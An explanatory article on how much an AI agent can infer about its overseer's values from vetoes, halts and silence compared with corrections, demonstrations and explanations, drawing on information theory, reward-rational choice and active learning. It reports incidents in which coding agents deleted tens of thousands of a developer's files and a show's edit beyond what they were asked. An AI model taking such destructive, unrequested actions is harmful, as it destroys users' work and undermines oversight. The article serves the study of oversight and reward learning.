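# How much an agent can learn from vetoes alone, compared with corrections, demonstrations and explanations

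## Halting, correcting, demonstrating and explaining

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer or moving a robot's arm, and has some freedom to choose them. Its overseer is the person or system that watches it and may step in. The simplest power an overseer can have is the veto, which is either a halt that stops the agent while it acts or a refusal that rejects an action it proposes. A veto includes no reason and no alternative. Under veto-only oversight, the agent gets no feedback from its overseer except vetoes and their absence.

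A veto is also evidence about what the overseer wants, so an agent that learns from vetoes should need fewer of them over time. It takes both mathematics and experiments to work out how much an agent can learn from vetoes compared with fuller replies.

### One deletion, five replies

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server that several teams use. The agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened for a month and proposes to delete it. The overseer knows that one of the teams needs the folder for a launch next week, but the agent doesn't.

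An overseer who can only veto clicks "deny", or kills the process if the deletion has already begun. The agent learns that leaving things alone was better than this deletion, but not whether the problem was the folder, the timing, the lack of a backup, or deleting anything at all.

Other replies give the agent more information than a veto does. In a preference comparison, the overseer chooses between two behaviours. For example, the agent offers to delete the folder or compress it, and the overseer picks compression. A correction improves part of what the agent did or proposed, so the overseer might edit the command to remove only the temporary files inside the folder. A demonstration is a complete example of the wanted behaviour, such as the overseer cleaning up the whole server while the agent records the steps. In an explanation, the overseer says what was wrong, where, or why: "Another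 team needs that folder. Ask the owner before you delete anything you didn't create."

A correction starts from the agent's own attempt and only has to improve on it, while a demonstration, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it, does not depend on any attempt. Demonstrations also tend to be longer, often covering a whole episode where a correction covers a few steps, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The same framework puts descriptive feedback in a separate class because it concerns features of behaviour, while the other kinds mostly concern single instances. The sentence about asking the owner, for example, applies to thousands of folders that the agent has not yet seen.

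Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret all these replies in the same way. They treat each reply as a choice from a set of options, the choice set, and assume that the better an option is, the more likely the overseer is to pick it. The agent then compares the reply with what the overseer could have done instead.

| Reply | Options the overseer chose among | What the agent can conclude, if the overseer chose without error |
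|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop the agent, or do nothing | Stopping is better than this deletion |
| Preference comparison | The two plans on offer | Compressing is better than deleting |
| Correction | Every edit the overseer could have made | This edit is better than the other edits |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the whole task | This clean-up is at least as good as any other |
| Explanation | Every sentence the overseer could have used | Plans that fit this sentence are better, on average, than plans that fit the others |

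For the halt, Jeon and colleagues built on the off-switch game, a one-move model of a person deciding whether to stop a robot. In their longer version, the robot compares what it did up to the halt, followed by standing still, with the course it would otherwise have completed. A veto is therefore a comparison in which one option is always to stop. They call the signal "very sparse", and their example of a small grid world, where a robot has to reach a goal and keep off a rug, helps explain why. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal gives the robot information about the rug but none about the goal. A demonstration gives it information about both, because the person chose that path over others, including some that never reach the goal.

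Restricting an overseer to the off switch also removes the information in their choice of feedback. When an overseer who could have corrected or explained uses the off switch instead, that choice is itself informative, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that robots should learn from it.

A bare "deny" also doesn't show what kind of thing the overseer objects to. It could be aimed at any of the four possible targets of human feedback that *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists: a particular action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference, or the limits of acceptable help.

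### Silence is a reply

An overseer who can veto an action can also choose not to intervene, and that choice is a signal too. If the overseer watches the agent delete ten folders and stops it at the eleventh, the agent has evidence from all eleven.

What a trainer's silence means depends on how that trainer gives feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes some trainers who reward right actions and ignore wrong ones, some who mainly punish, and some who hardly respond at all. Silence suggests disapproval if the trainer usually rewards right actions, but approval if the trainer mainly punishes. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that interpreting silence correctly can speed up learning significantly. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover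 and colleagues had 26 people train a program to play a Pac-Man game. They found that the value of the feedback depended on both what the researchers had told the trainers and how the program interpreted silence.

Veto-only oversight partly solves this by design. The overseer has no way to reward anything, so the agent can reasonably treat silence as consent, although the overseer may also be silent because they are absent.

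### Preventing harm, learning fast, learning at all

People often expect a single stop button to prevent harm in the moment, teach the agent quickly, and eventually teach it everything the overseer cares about. A real deletion shows how different these jobs are.

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted much of his working environment. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") gives the details. The developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten tasks went well. In the eleventh, the test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the original files, and the agent followed them while cleaning up. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were due for deletion anyway and 48,218 belonged to the working environment. This took 103 seconds,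 according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

A refusal before the clean-up began would have saved all 48,218 files, even if the agent had learned nothing from it. A halt would have had to come within 103 seconds, from somebody who understood what was happening. Somebody also has to be watching, and apparently nobody was in the case Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Whether a veto arrives in time depends on access rights, alarms and reaction speed, which is a serious problem but a separate one from learning.

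That same refusal would have taught the agent little. It would have covered both the 7,300 files that had to go and the 48,218 that had to stay, without distinguishing them. The agent would have needed more vetoes, on smaller operations, to learn the difference, and the number of vetoes would have determined how fast it learned.

Two overseers with different values might veto exactly the same things. Nobody could then tell them apart by their vetoes, however long the record, so an agent that had learned to avoid every veto might still not know which overseer it was working for.

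### Coins, bits and twenty rules

Answering either question requires a way to write down what the overseer values. This is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number for how good it is. The agent doesn't know the true reward function, so it starts with a set of candidate rules or reward functions, called a hypothesis class, and uses each reply to rule out some candidates or trust them less. If the overseer objects to deletions only in the week before a launch, and none of the candidates takes dates into account, the agent won't reach the right answer however many replies it gets. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* states that an agent must be able to recognise when its own representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach.

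*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced the bit, which can be used to measure the information in a reply. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin has landed heads. One symbol from a teleprinter with 32 symbols represents five bits, because five such questions can identify it.

A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives less. Most flips come out as expected, and only the occasional tails is news. The average information per flip is the coin's entropy. If p is the probability of heads, the entropy is

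h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for the bent one, and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. If p is instead the probability of a veto, h(p) is the average information in a reply that can only be a veto or silence.

The mutual information between an overseer's reply and the overseer's values is the number of bits that the reply removes, on average, from the agent's uncertainty about those values. It can never be larger than the reply's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the reply is, and with a careless overseer it can be much smaller. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result. If the friend always calls it correctly, each call removes one bit of uncertainty about the coin. If the friend misreads one flip in ten, a call removes about 0.53 bits on average. If the friend ignores the coin and calls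 "heads" or "tails" at random, the calls remove no uncertainty, even though they are just as unpredictable.

Suppose an agent on a company server has to learn 20 independent yes-or-no rules about what it may do, such as whether it may delete files it did not create, email customers, or restart a machine during working hours. At the start, it considers both answers to each rule equally likely. Its hypothesis class then contains 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible rulebooks. Its uncertainty is 20 bits, for the same reason that 20 two-way switches can store 20 bits in Shannon's account. An overseer with time to write out the answers could supply all 20 bits in one message, but an overseer who can only veto has to supply them through refusals and silences as the agent proposes one action after another.

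Real values are messier than this, because rules overlap, have exceptions and differ in importance. Bits don't measure importance. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure, so a rule about wiping backups and a rule about naming files count for one bit each. A language model also starts with some knowledge, since it was trained on enough human writing to predict that people mind losing their files. The information it still lacks probably concerns local matters, like who needs which folder next week.

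### What a reply costs

The case for vetoes is that they take little time and effort to give. A user can allow or deny a coding agent's command in a second or two. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that binary ratings are quick and easy to give when training robots, but that a robot needs more of them.

The size of the saving depends on the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had the same trained labellers write summaries of book passages and choose between pairs of machine-written ones. Choosing was about three times as fast as writing. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, although the two approaches performed about equally with half as much data. The comparisons always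 refined a model that had already learned from demonstrations, so the result does not show that comparisons alone would have been enough.

Explanations can take much longer to collect. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, asked 32 professional annotators for 4,200 judgments on pairs of chatbot replies. A judgment took a little under a minute on average. The annotators then watched a replay of their own screen and talked through their reasons, which took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. Language models predicted each annotator's remaining judgments from a handful of examples, choosing among three answers. They were right 48.9% of the time on harmlessness and 50.1% on helpfulness when the examples contained only judgments, and 50.5% and 53.7% when the examples also included the reasons.

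That is a small gain for five extra minutes. Extra examples also helped little. Going from four to eight raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points, averaged over all conditions. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may benefit more from both. He and colleagues also warn that the reasons people give after a decision may partly rationalise it.

An overseer who gives a physical robot less feedback may save hardly any time, because the robot itself is slow. In *ASkDAgger*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) timed a teacher in an assembly task. Approving the robot's plan took 3.7 seconds on average, and marking the right action took 7.0. But every action also needed about 33 seconds of resetting, computing and movement, so the totals were roughly 37 and 40 seconds. The timings come from a 45-minute video of a single experiment, and Luijkx and colleagues stress that they depend heavily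 on the task and the interface.

Forms of feedback are therefore best compared by how much information they give the agent per minute of the overseer's attention. An explanation that takes as long as five verdicts is a better use of time if it settles more than the five verdicts would. A veto takes only seconds when the overseer already understands what the agent is about to do. Most of the minute that He and colleagues measured was presumably spent reading.

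### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs about information and about the number of questions a learner must ask apply to every agent that meets their assumptions, however capable. They can establish that something is impossible or takes at least a certain number of replies, but not that real overseers behave as assumed.

Simulated overseers let researchers check exactly how close an agent came to the true reward function, because the researchers wrote that function. But a simulated overseer may not give feedback the way a person would. Cederborg and colleagues compared their 26 human teachers with a program that gave feedback based on one known winning strategy, and the human feedback produced the better player. They suggest that people may have been more willing to let the learner explore other ways of winning.

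Studies with human teachers and physical robots capture the effects of fatigue, inattention and ambiguous silence, but they usually have few participants and short tasks. In experiments on language models, researchers can hold the task fixed and vary only the reply, from a bare verdict to a full explanation, but the model's earlier training makes it hard to tell how much it learned from the reply and how much it already knew. Records of deployed agents show what overseers approve and refuse in real work. But nobody knows those overseers' true reward functions, so a recorded approval might reflect agreement, haste or a failure to look.

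## How much information one veto can carry

Under veto-only oversight, an agent can learn no more than the total entropy h(p) of the vetoes and silences it receives, however well it interprets them.

### Adding up the replies

Let V stand for the overseer's values, R₁ to Rₙ for n replies, and H for entropy. The information that the replies give about V is the uncertainty about the replies, minus the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who already knew V:

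I(V; R₁…Rₙ) = H(R₁…Rₙ) − H(R₁…Rₙ | V).

The last term cannot be negative, so the agent cannot learn more from the replies than their joint entropy. The joint entropy is at most the sum of the separate entropies, and it is less than that sum whenever the agent can partly predict one reply from another, as when it proposes nearly the same deletion twice.

If proposal i has a probability pᵢ of drawing a veto, the reply to it has entropy h(pᵢ). Because the curve of h bulges upward all the way, the average of h over several veto rates is never more than h of the average rate. With p as the average rate,

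I(V; R₁…Rₙ) ≤ h(p₁) + … + h(pₙ) ≤ n h(p).

Choosing each proposal based on earlier replies does not raise this ceiling, because the choice adds nothing to the information the agent already had.

The server agent in the earlier example lacked 20 bits, one for each rule. If the overseer vetoes half of its proposals, h(0.5) = 1 and the agent needs at least 20 decisions. If the overseer vetoes 3%, h(0.03) is about 0.194 and the agent needs at least 103.

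Only about three of those 103 decisions would be vetoes, but they would supply most of the 20 bits needed to settle the 20 rules. One veto can give an agent much more than one bit if the agent didn't expect it. If the overseer makes no mistakes, a reply that the agent expected with probability p rules out all but a share p of the candidate rulebooks, which gives the agent −log₂ p bits. A veto with a probability of 3% gives about 5.1 bits, and a silence about 0.04. The three vetoes would therefore supply about 15.6 bits, and the hundred silences the other 4.4.

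Reaching the ceiling at a 3% veto rate takes proposals that only a few of the candidate rulebooks forbid, and the agent may not have any. Most of the candidate rulebooks tend to forbid large plans, so the agent learns little when one is refused. Suppose a plan touches five unsettled rules, each equally likely to forbid or allow it, and the overseer will refuse the plan if any of the five forbids it. The agent should expect a refusal 31 times out of 32. A refusal rules out only one of the 32 combinations and is worth less than 0.05 bits, whereas silence would have settled all five rules.

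An agent that tests one rule per proposal avoids this, but it should expect vetoes on half of its 20 tests. To keep its veto rate at 3%, it would have to make about 333 decisions for those 10 vetoes, nearly all of them on matters it had already settled. So an agent that gets few vetoes because it rarely proposes anything it is unsure about also learns slowly.

### Mistakes and bottlenecks

Overseers sometimes press the wrong button. If an overseer flips one reply in 100 at random, even somebody who knows the overseer's values is left with h(0.01), or about 0.081 bits, of uncertainty about each reply. At a 3% veto rate, each reply then carries about 0.114 bits of information, and the minimum number of decisions needed to learn 20 rules rises from 103 to about 176. This small error rate has a large effect because vetoes are rare, so nearly a third of them would be mistakes.

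*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) describes human feedback as a two-stage channel. A person's values shape a judgment about the case, and that judgment shapes the reply. By the data-processing inequality, the reply cannot contain more information about the values than either stage lets through. An overseer may understand exactly why a deletion is wrong, but a "deny" button lets through at most one bit. A text box lets the second stage carry more information, and the limit then becomes how well the overseer has understood the case.

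Cao also uses Fano's inequality, which converts a shortage of bits into a minimum chance of error. If M candidates are equally likely at the start and the agent has gained I bits, it will name the wrong candidate with a probability of at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

After 50 decisions at a 3% veto rate, the server agent has received at most 9.7 bits of information, so it will make at least one mistake in the rulebook at least 46% of the time. It could still get most of the rules right.

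Cao concludes that more feedback alone cannot push the error below this kind of limit, but assumes that the learner acts on one piece of feedback about each target. If the overseer's rules stay the same and the overseer keeps replying, the maximum amount the learner can learn rises with every reply. A similar count of bits supports the argument that a language model trained on pass-or-fail verdicts learns at most one bit per attempt.

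### Wider replies, and the moment of a halt

The same arithmetic applies to fuller replies. An overseer who chooses a correction from 16 alternatives gives at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and one who writes out all the rules gives 20 bits.

| Reply | Possible replies | Most bits per reply | Fewest replies for 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto or silence, 3% vetoes | 2 | 0.19 | 103 |
| Veto or silence, 50% vetoes | 2 | 1 | 20 |
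| Correction chosen from 16 alternatives | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Halt at one of 100 steps, or no halt | 101 | 6.66 | 4 |
| Message stating every rule | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1 |

A correction carries 4 bits only if the agent considers all 16 alternatives equally likely and each one implies different rules. It then carries about as much information as 21 decisions at a 3% veto rate.

The halt does well in the table because its timing is informative. If an agent works through 100 steps and the overseer can stop it at any of them or let it finish, there are 101 outcomes and up to log₂ 101 bits, about 6.7. But all 101 outcomes are equally likely only if the overseer halts 100 runs out of 101. If the overseer halts 3% of runs, the ceiling is

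h(0.03) + 0.03 × log₂ 100 ≈ 0.39 bits per run.

The timing of a veto doubles the information in the signal, which lowers the minimum for 20 rules to 51 runs. The overseer also has to watch every run from start to finish.

This assumes that the timing of a halt identifies its cause exactly. The agent can subtract a fixed delay, but an unpredictable one loses information. If the overseer may react anywhere from zero to nine steps late, each halt loses log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which is half of what its timing could have given. A cautious overseer may also halt before the event they want to prevent. An overseer who stops a robot at step 40 may dislike what happened at step 39, or may fear something that would have happened at step 60.

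Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that people often don't react to a single bad step. Eight people supervised a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks and could take over at any time. The researchers scored each moment using a separately trained expert policy. The robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't. The difference was that progress had stalled or reversed over the steps before a takeover. An agent that blamed the last action before a halt would often blame the wrong one.

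In a larger study, people tended to intervene late. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who watched a robot arm put blocks into holes and could push it towards the right one. They made 3,585 corrections, many near the end of the movement. Timing helped a model infer the intended hole from the start of a push, but only when the researchers left out corrections from the last tenth of the movement. When those were included, the model did better without timing, using only the position and direction of the push. The same group had earlier found that people step in sooner when a robot looks competent, so the timing also depends on what they expect of the robot.

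Both studies looked at people who could take over or push, and people with only a stop button may time their interventions differently.

### From a reply to a belief

To interpret a particular veto, an agent needs a model of how an overseer's values lead to one reply rather than another, not just a limit on how much information a veto can carry. Jeon and colleagues provide such a model in their reward-rational choice framework, which treats every reply as a choice from a set of options.

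The agent starts with the choice set C. It then needs a grounding, written ψ, which maps each option to a robot behaviour or a spread of behaviours. A reward function can score a path across a room, but not a button press or a sentence, so the grounding translates the button press into a path. The agent then assumes that the overseer chooses option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

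where r is the overseer's reward function and the sum covers every option c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann model. The number β measures how reliably the overseer picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always choosing the best. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, with no other assumption about how they choose.

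The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

Suppose the server agent is considering two candidate reward functions. Deleting old folders is harmful under one, with a reward of −2, and useful under the other, with a reward of +2. Stopping has a reward of 0 under both, and β is 1. By the formula, the overseer has an 88% chance of vetoing a deletion if it is harmful and a 12% chance if it is useful. If the agent starts with even odds, one veto makes it 88% confident that deletion is harmful, a gain of about 0.47 bits. A second veto on a similar deletion raises its confidence to 98%. If the overseer were flawless, the first veto would have made the agent certain, a gain of one full bit.

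The grid world with the rug shows how the available options limit what an agent can conclude from a reply. The candidate reward functions have three weights, for staying off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate several replies by assuming that the person always picks the best option, so each reply simply rules out some candidates.

A comparison cuts the space of candidates in half. If two paths reach the goal and a person chooses the one that avoids the rug, the agent can rule out every candidate in which walking on the rug is good.

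A demonstration rules out those candidates too, along with those in which the goal is bad. Because some of the alternative paths just graze the rug, it also rules out those in which dirtying the rug is good.

In a correction, the person pushes the robot at one point, and the grounding smoothly bends the rest of the path through the new position. The result is similar to a demonstration, except that every possible correction still ends at the goal, so the robot learns nothing about whether the goal matters.

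"Avoid the rug" stands for all the paths to the goal that stay off the rug. In this example, it is about as informative as the correction. The robot also considers what else the person might have said. For example, a robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay put.

A person who presses "off" shows that they prefer the robot standing still to it finishing its path. Suppose the rest of the path crosses the rug and then reaches the goal. Pressing "off" rules out the candidates in which reaching the goal makes up for crossing the rug. The person might still want the robot to reach the goal but dislike it crossing the rug even more, or they might not care about the rug and dislike the robot reaching the goal. The robot would need to see the person's reaction to another path to separate these two possibilities.

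In this version the person has two options, so the robot ignores when the halt came. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead treat the person as choosing among all the stopping points on the path. This lets the robot learn from the timing, but it assumes that the person can see the whole planned path beforehand, which someone watching an agent work in real time usually can't do.

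### How much room each reply leaves

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many candidates remain after each kind of feedback. They used a small grid world with two features and a teacher who never made mistakes. They gave the learner between 1 and 20 replies of one kind and repeated each setting 100 times with random replies. Halts left the largest share of candidates however many replies the learner received, followed by corrections, comparisons and demonstrations. Comparisons kept ruling out candidates and nearly caught up with demonstrations after 15 replies, while halts and corrections levelled off early.

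Learning from halts levels off because each halt concerns a single path. The halted path and the completed path share a beginning, which cancels out when the robot compares them. The difference depends only on features of places along that path, so a halt can't give the robot information about anything the path never touched. A comparison can include a second path with different features.

Halts did teach better than comparisons in one test, where the robot's world contained lava and the teacher gave feedback at random. The halts clustered just before the robot entered the lava, and avoiding lava mattered most. Two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so the comparisons were mostly uninformative. A few bits about the most important part of a task can therefore be more useful than many bits about the rest.

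*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) goes further and classifies emergency stops as feedback that can supplement other kinds but cannot produce a reward model on its own. The entropy ceiling doesn't imply this, because an agent could still learn any finite set of rules from enough vetoes, given suitable proposals.

### Choosing what to ask for

An agent that can request different kinds of feedback can use the same model to decide between them. For each kind, Jeon and colleagues compute the expected information gain:

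E[ log₂ ( P(c | r) / Σ b(r′) P(c | r′) ) ].

Here b is the agent's current belief about the candidates, and the expectation runs over candidates and the replies they would produce. The fraction is the probability of a reply under one candidate divided by its overall probability. If every candidate predicts the same reply, the fraction is 1 and the gain is zero. The gain is the mutual information between the reply and the reward function, so the entropy ceiling applies to it. The agent asks for the kind of feedback with the highest gain, and can count the overseer's time against that gain.

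The researchers tested the idea on demonstrations and comparisons in eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 squares, using four for teaching and four for testing. The reward depended on the colours of the squares. A simulated person answered ten requests, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many candidate reward functions at first but few after that, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more. A robot that could choose between them did best by starting with demonstrations and then switching to comparisons. It ended with fewer surviving candidates and lower regret than with demonstrations alone, and it took fewer rounds than with comparisons alone.

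The test included no halts, and it didn't treat the two kinds of feedback quite equally. Instead of the formula, the robot used the number of candidates it expected to have left. It took the average outcome for demonstrations and the worst outcome for comparisons, which puts comparisons at a disadvantage. Either standard can be reasonable. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes using the worst case throughout, so that the learner picks the feedback with the largest guaranteed reduction in error. Under a worst-case rule measured in bits, a proposal with a 3% chance of a veto is nearly worthless, because the likely silence gives 0.04 bits. Under that rule, the agent should look for proposals that it expects the overseer to veto half the time.

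The ranking also depends on how careful the overseer is. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative when the person chose well, but comparisons overtook them when the person chose carelessly, even when β was the same for both. A careless demonstrator can pick any path, and many paths are uninformative. In a comparison, the robot can choose two options that are both worth asking about. A larger choice set therefore raises the maximum information a reply can carry, but the person's actual reply may carry much less.

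### Halting instead of correcting

Jeon and colleagues call an overseer's choice between kinds of feedback the meta-choice, and model it with the Boltzmann formula too. In their model, the overseer tends to pick the kind of feedback that leads to better behaviour, and a separate number, β₀, represents how reliably they do so.

In one simulation, a robot heads for a goal near some lava, and a person can either correct its path or switch it off. Switching it off is best in one layout, where every available correction leads through lava, and a correction is best in the other. A naive robot learns only from the feedback it receives, while a second robot also considers the option the person passed over. When the person switches it off, the second robot becomes more confident that lava is bad, because even a corrected path to the goal wasn't worth taking. When the person corrects it instead of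 switching it off, it treats that choice as evidence that reaching the goal matters. The second robot had lower regret in new worlds, and its advantage grew with β₀.

Jeon and colleagues also tried giving the robot the wrong β₀. When the simulated person chose the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice had badly distorted beliefs and high regret. When the person was at least moderately deliberate, the wrong β₀ made little difference to the robot's beliefs.

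Halting is quicker, which gives real overseers a reason to halt that has nothing to do with lava. Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include a person's effort, but effort did not affect the simulated person's choices. A robot that ignored effort would mistake a busy overseer for one who saw no acceptable way to continue.

### When the model of the overseer is wrong

The entropy ceiling holds for any overseer. The agent's model of the overseer determines how much of the available information it can use, and a bad model can leave the agent with less accurate beliefs than it had before the reply.

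An agent can also go wrong by misjudging the choice set, the options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

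Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava. Most errors did no harm, and the median regret was zero for every type. Average regret was highest, at 2.06, when the robot assumed the person had a better option that they lacked and also missed options that they did have. It was 0.23 when the robot assumed extra options but missed none. In an extreme case, the person's least bad path was the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person preferred long paths through lava.

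They suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) argues for underestimating it instead, using the example of a beginner who can't keep a cup upright while guiding a robot arm. If the robot assumes the beginner could have kept it upright, it will conclude that they wanted the spill. The formula accounts for both recommendations. Adding options that are worse than the person's choice makes that choice look better, but adding better options that were never really available makes the person seem to want the wrong thing.

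An overseer chooses between vetoing a proposal and allowing it only if they look at it. Suppose the overseer of the server agent, which still has its two candidates, says nothing about five deletions in a row. If the agent assumes that the overseer checked all five, it moves from even odds to about 22,000 to 1 that deletion is useful. If the overseer looks at only a random half of the proposals, the correct odds are about 13 to 1.

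An agent can also misjudge the overseer's reliability, β. Ghosal and colleagues show that when a person makes a mistake, the probability the agent assigns to that reply under the true reward function falls exponentially as its estimate of β rises. An agent that overestimates β therefore becomes confident in the mistake, while one that underestimates it only learns more cautiously. They found the same asymmetry in simulations that included halts, and they recommend guessing low when in doubt.

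The Boltzmann formula may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared a model that predicted interventions only from how efficient the robot's path was, a common version of the Boltzmann approach, with one that used seven features of the robot's motion. The seven-feature model better predicted whether and when people would step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by how well they did with real users, then repeated the ranking with simulated users. A simulated user that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the real users, while one that reacted to single bad actions matched it less closely. However, the researchers had tuned the progress-based user on human data, which gave it an advantage.

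Theoretical work on demonstrations suggests that such errors can matter a lot. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before a learner draws faulty conclusions. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), finds that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

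*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows a similar worst case but gives more reason for optimism about ordinary cases. Under an added assumption about the shape of the person's choice probabilities, the error in the inferred reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model of the person. In experiments with several human biases, better models of the person consistently led to better reward estimates.

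Researchers can improve the model by measuring β. Ghosal and colleagues measured it by asking people to give feedback for reward functions that the robot already had. In a study with seven people, using the measured β instead of a default of 1 gave better results for demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult on purpose, and no worse results for comparisons. The participants gave no halts, so the study did not measure how reliably people use a stop button.

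## How many questions an agent must ask

The entropy ceiling gives the fewest replies an agent could need if its proposals were ideal, which they may not be. Under veto-only oversight, each proposal is a yes-or-no question, where silence means yes and a veto means no. Research on active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases to ask about, shows how many such questions an agent needs to learn different kinds of rule. Most of the results assume that the overseer makes no mistakes and that the overseer's rule is in the agent's hypothesis class.

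### A spending limit and a time slot

A company lets an agent buy cloud storage up to a limit that the agent doesn't know. The limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000, and the overseer vetoes any purchase above it. The agent first proposes a purchase of $501. If the overseer vetoes it, the limit is between $1 and $500. Otherwise, it is between $501 and $1,000. Each further proposal can halve the remaining range, so ten proposals are always enough to find the limit, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) give a general version of this result in *Active classification with comparison queries*. If n cases are sorted by size and a threshold determines the answer for each, the learner can work out all n answers by asking for at most log₂ n + 2 of them.

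An agent that halves the range with each proposal is vetoed about half the time. An agent that must limit its vetoes can make more proposals instead. If it is allowed only one veto, it has to raise its proposed purchase a dollar at a time and may need 999 proposals. If it is allowed two vetoes, it needs at most 45 proposals, and with three it needs at most 19.

The same company also wants the agent to take a database offline for repairs. There are 1,000 possible time slots, exactly one suits every team, and the overseer refuses all the others. Each refusal rules out only one slot, so the agent gets about 500 refusals on average and 999 in the worst case. Combining slots into one proposal wouldn't speed this up, because the overseer would refuse a plan to shut the database down in 500 slots whether or not the right one was among them.

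Both agents start with 1,000 candidates, so each needs about 10 bits of information to identify the right one. The reply to the $501 purchase provides one bit. The reply to the first time slot provides about 0.011 bits, because the agent can already be 99.9% sure it will be a veto.

If exactly one slot is unacceptable instead, finding it can also take 999 proposals, but at most one of them is vetoed and the rest go ahead.

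### What makes a rule easy to find

The agent with the spending limit can always find a proposal that about half of the remaining candidates would allow. The agent with the time slots can't do this until only two candidates remain. The number of candidates is the same in both cases, so the reason must be how the candidates differ in what they allow.

The best-known measure of a hypothesis class is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 20 for the 20 independent rules on the company server. It is 1 for the spending limit, because no limit refuses a $300 purchase and allows a $700 one. It is also 1 for the time slot, because no candidate allows two slots.

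A passive learner gets answers about randomly drawn cases, and VC dimension largely determines how many examples it needs. VC dimension doesn't explain why one of these rules takes ten questions and the other takes hundreds.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, use a different measure, the star number. It is defined by taking one candidate as the centre and finding a set of cases in which each case has its own rival candidate, which disagrees with the centre on that case and agrees with it on all the others in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. If the centre is the true rule, the learner has to check every case in the set, because each unchecked case leaves a rival that has not been ruled out.

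In the time-slot example, if the centre is "only slot 1", each of the other 999 slots has a rival that allows it, so the star number is 999. The star number for the spending limit is only 2. With a $500 limit as the centre, a $499 limit changes the answer for a $500 purchase, and a $501 limit changes it for a $501 purchase. A $510 purchase can't join the set, because any limit that allows it also allows a $501 purchase.

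Hanneke and Yang prove that, up to constant factors, a learner that accepts an error rate of ε needs at least as many questions as the smaller of the star number and 1/ε. If the agent with the time slots accepts being wrong in 1% of cases, it may need on the order of 100 questions. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε when the star number is finite, but when it is infinite, choosing which questions to ask hardly helps in the worst case.

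Many ordinary rules have an infinite star number. An example is a daily maintenance window with an unknown start and end, because a short enough window could fall between any two times the agent has tried. But if the agent knows that the window lasts at least two hours, the star number is between 24 and 26. The agent can try times spread across the day until the overseer accepts one, then find each end by binary search.

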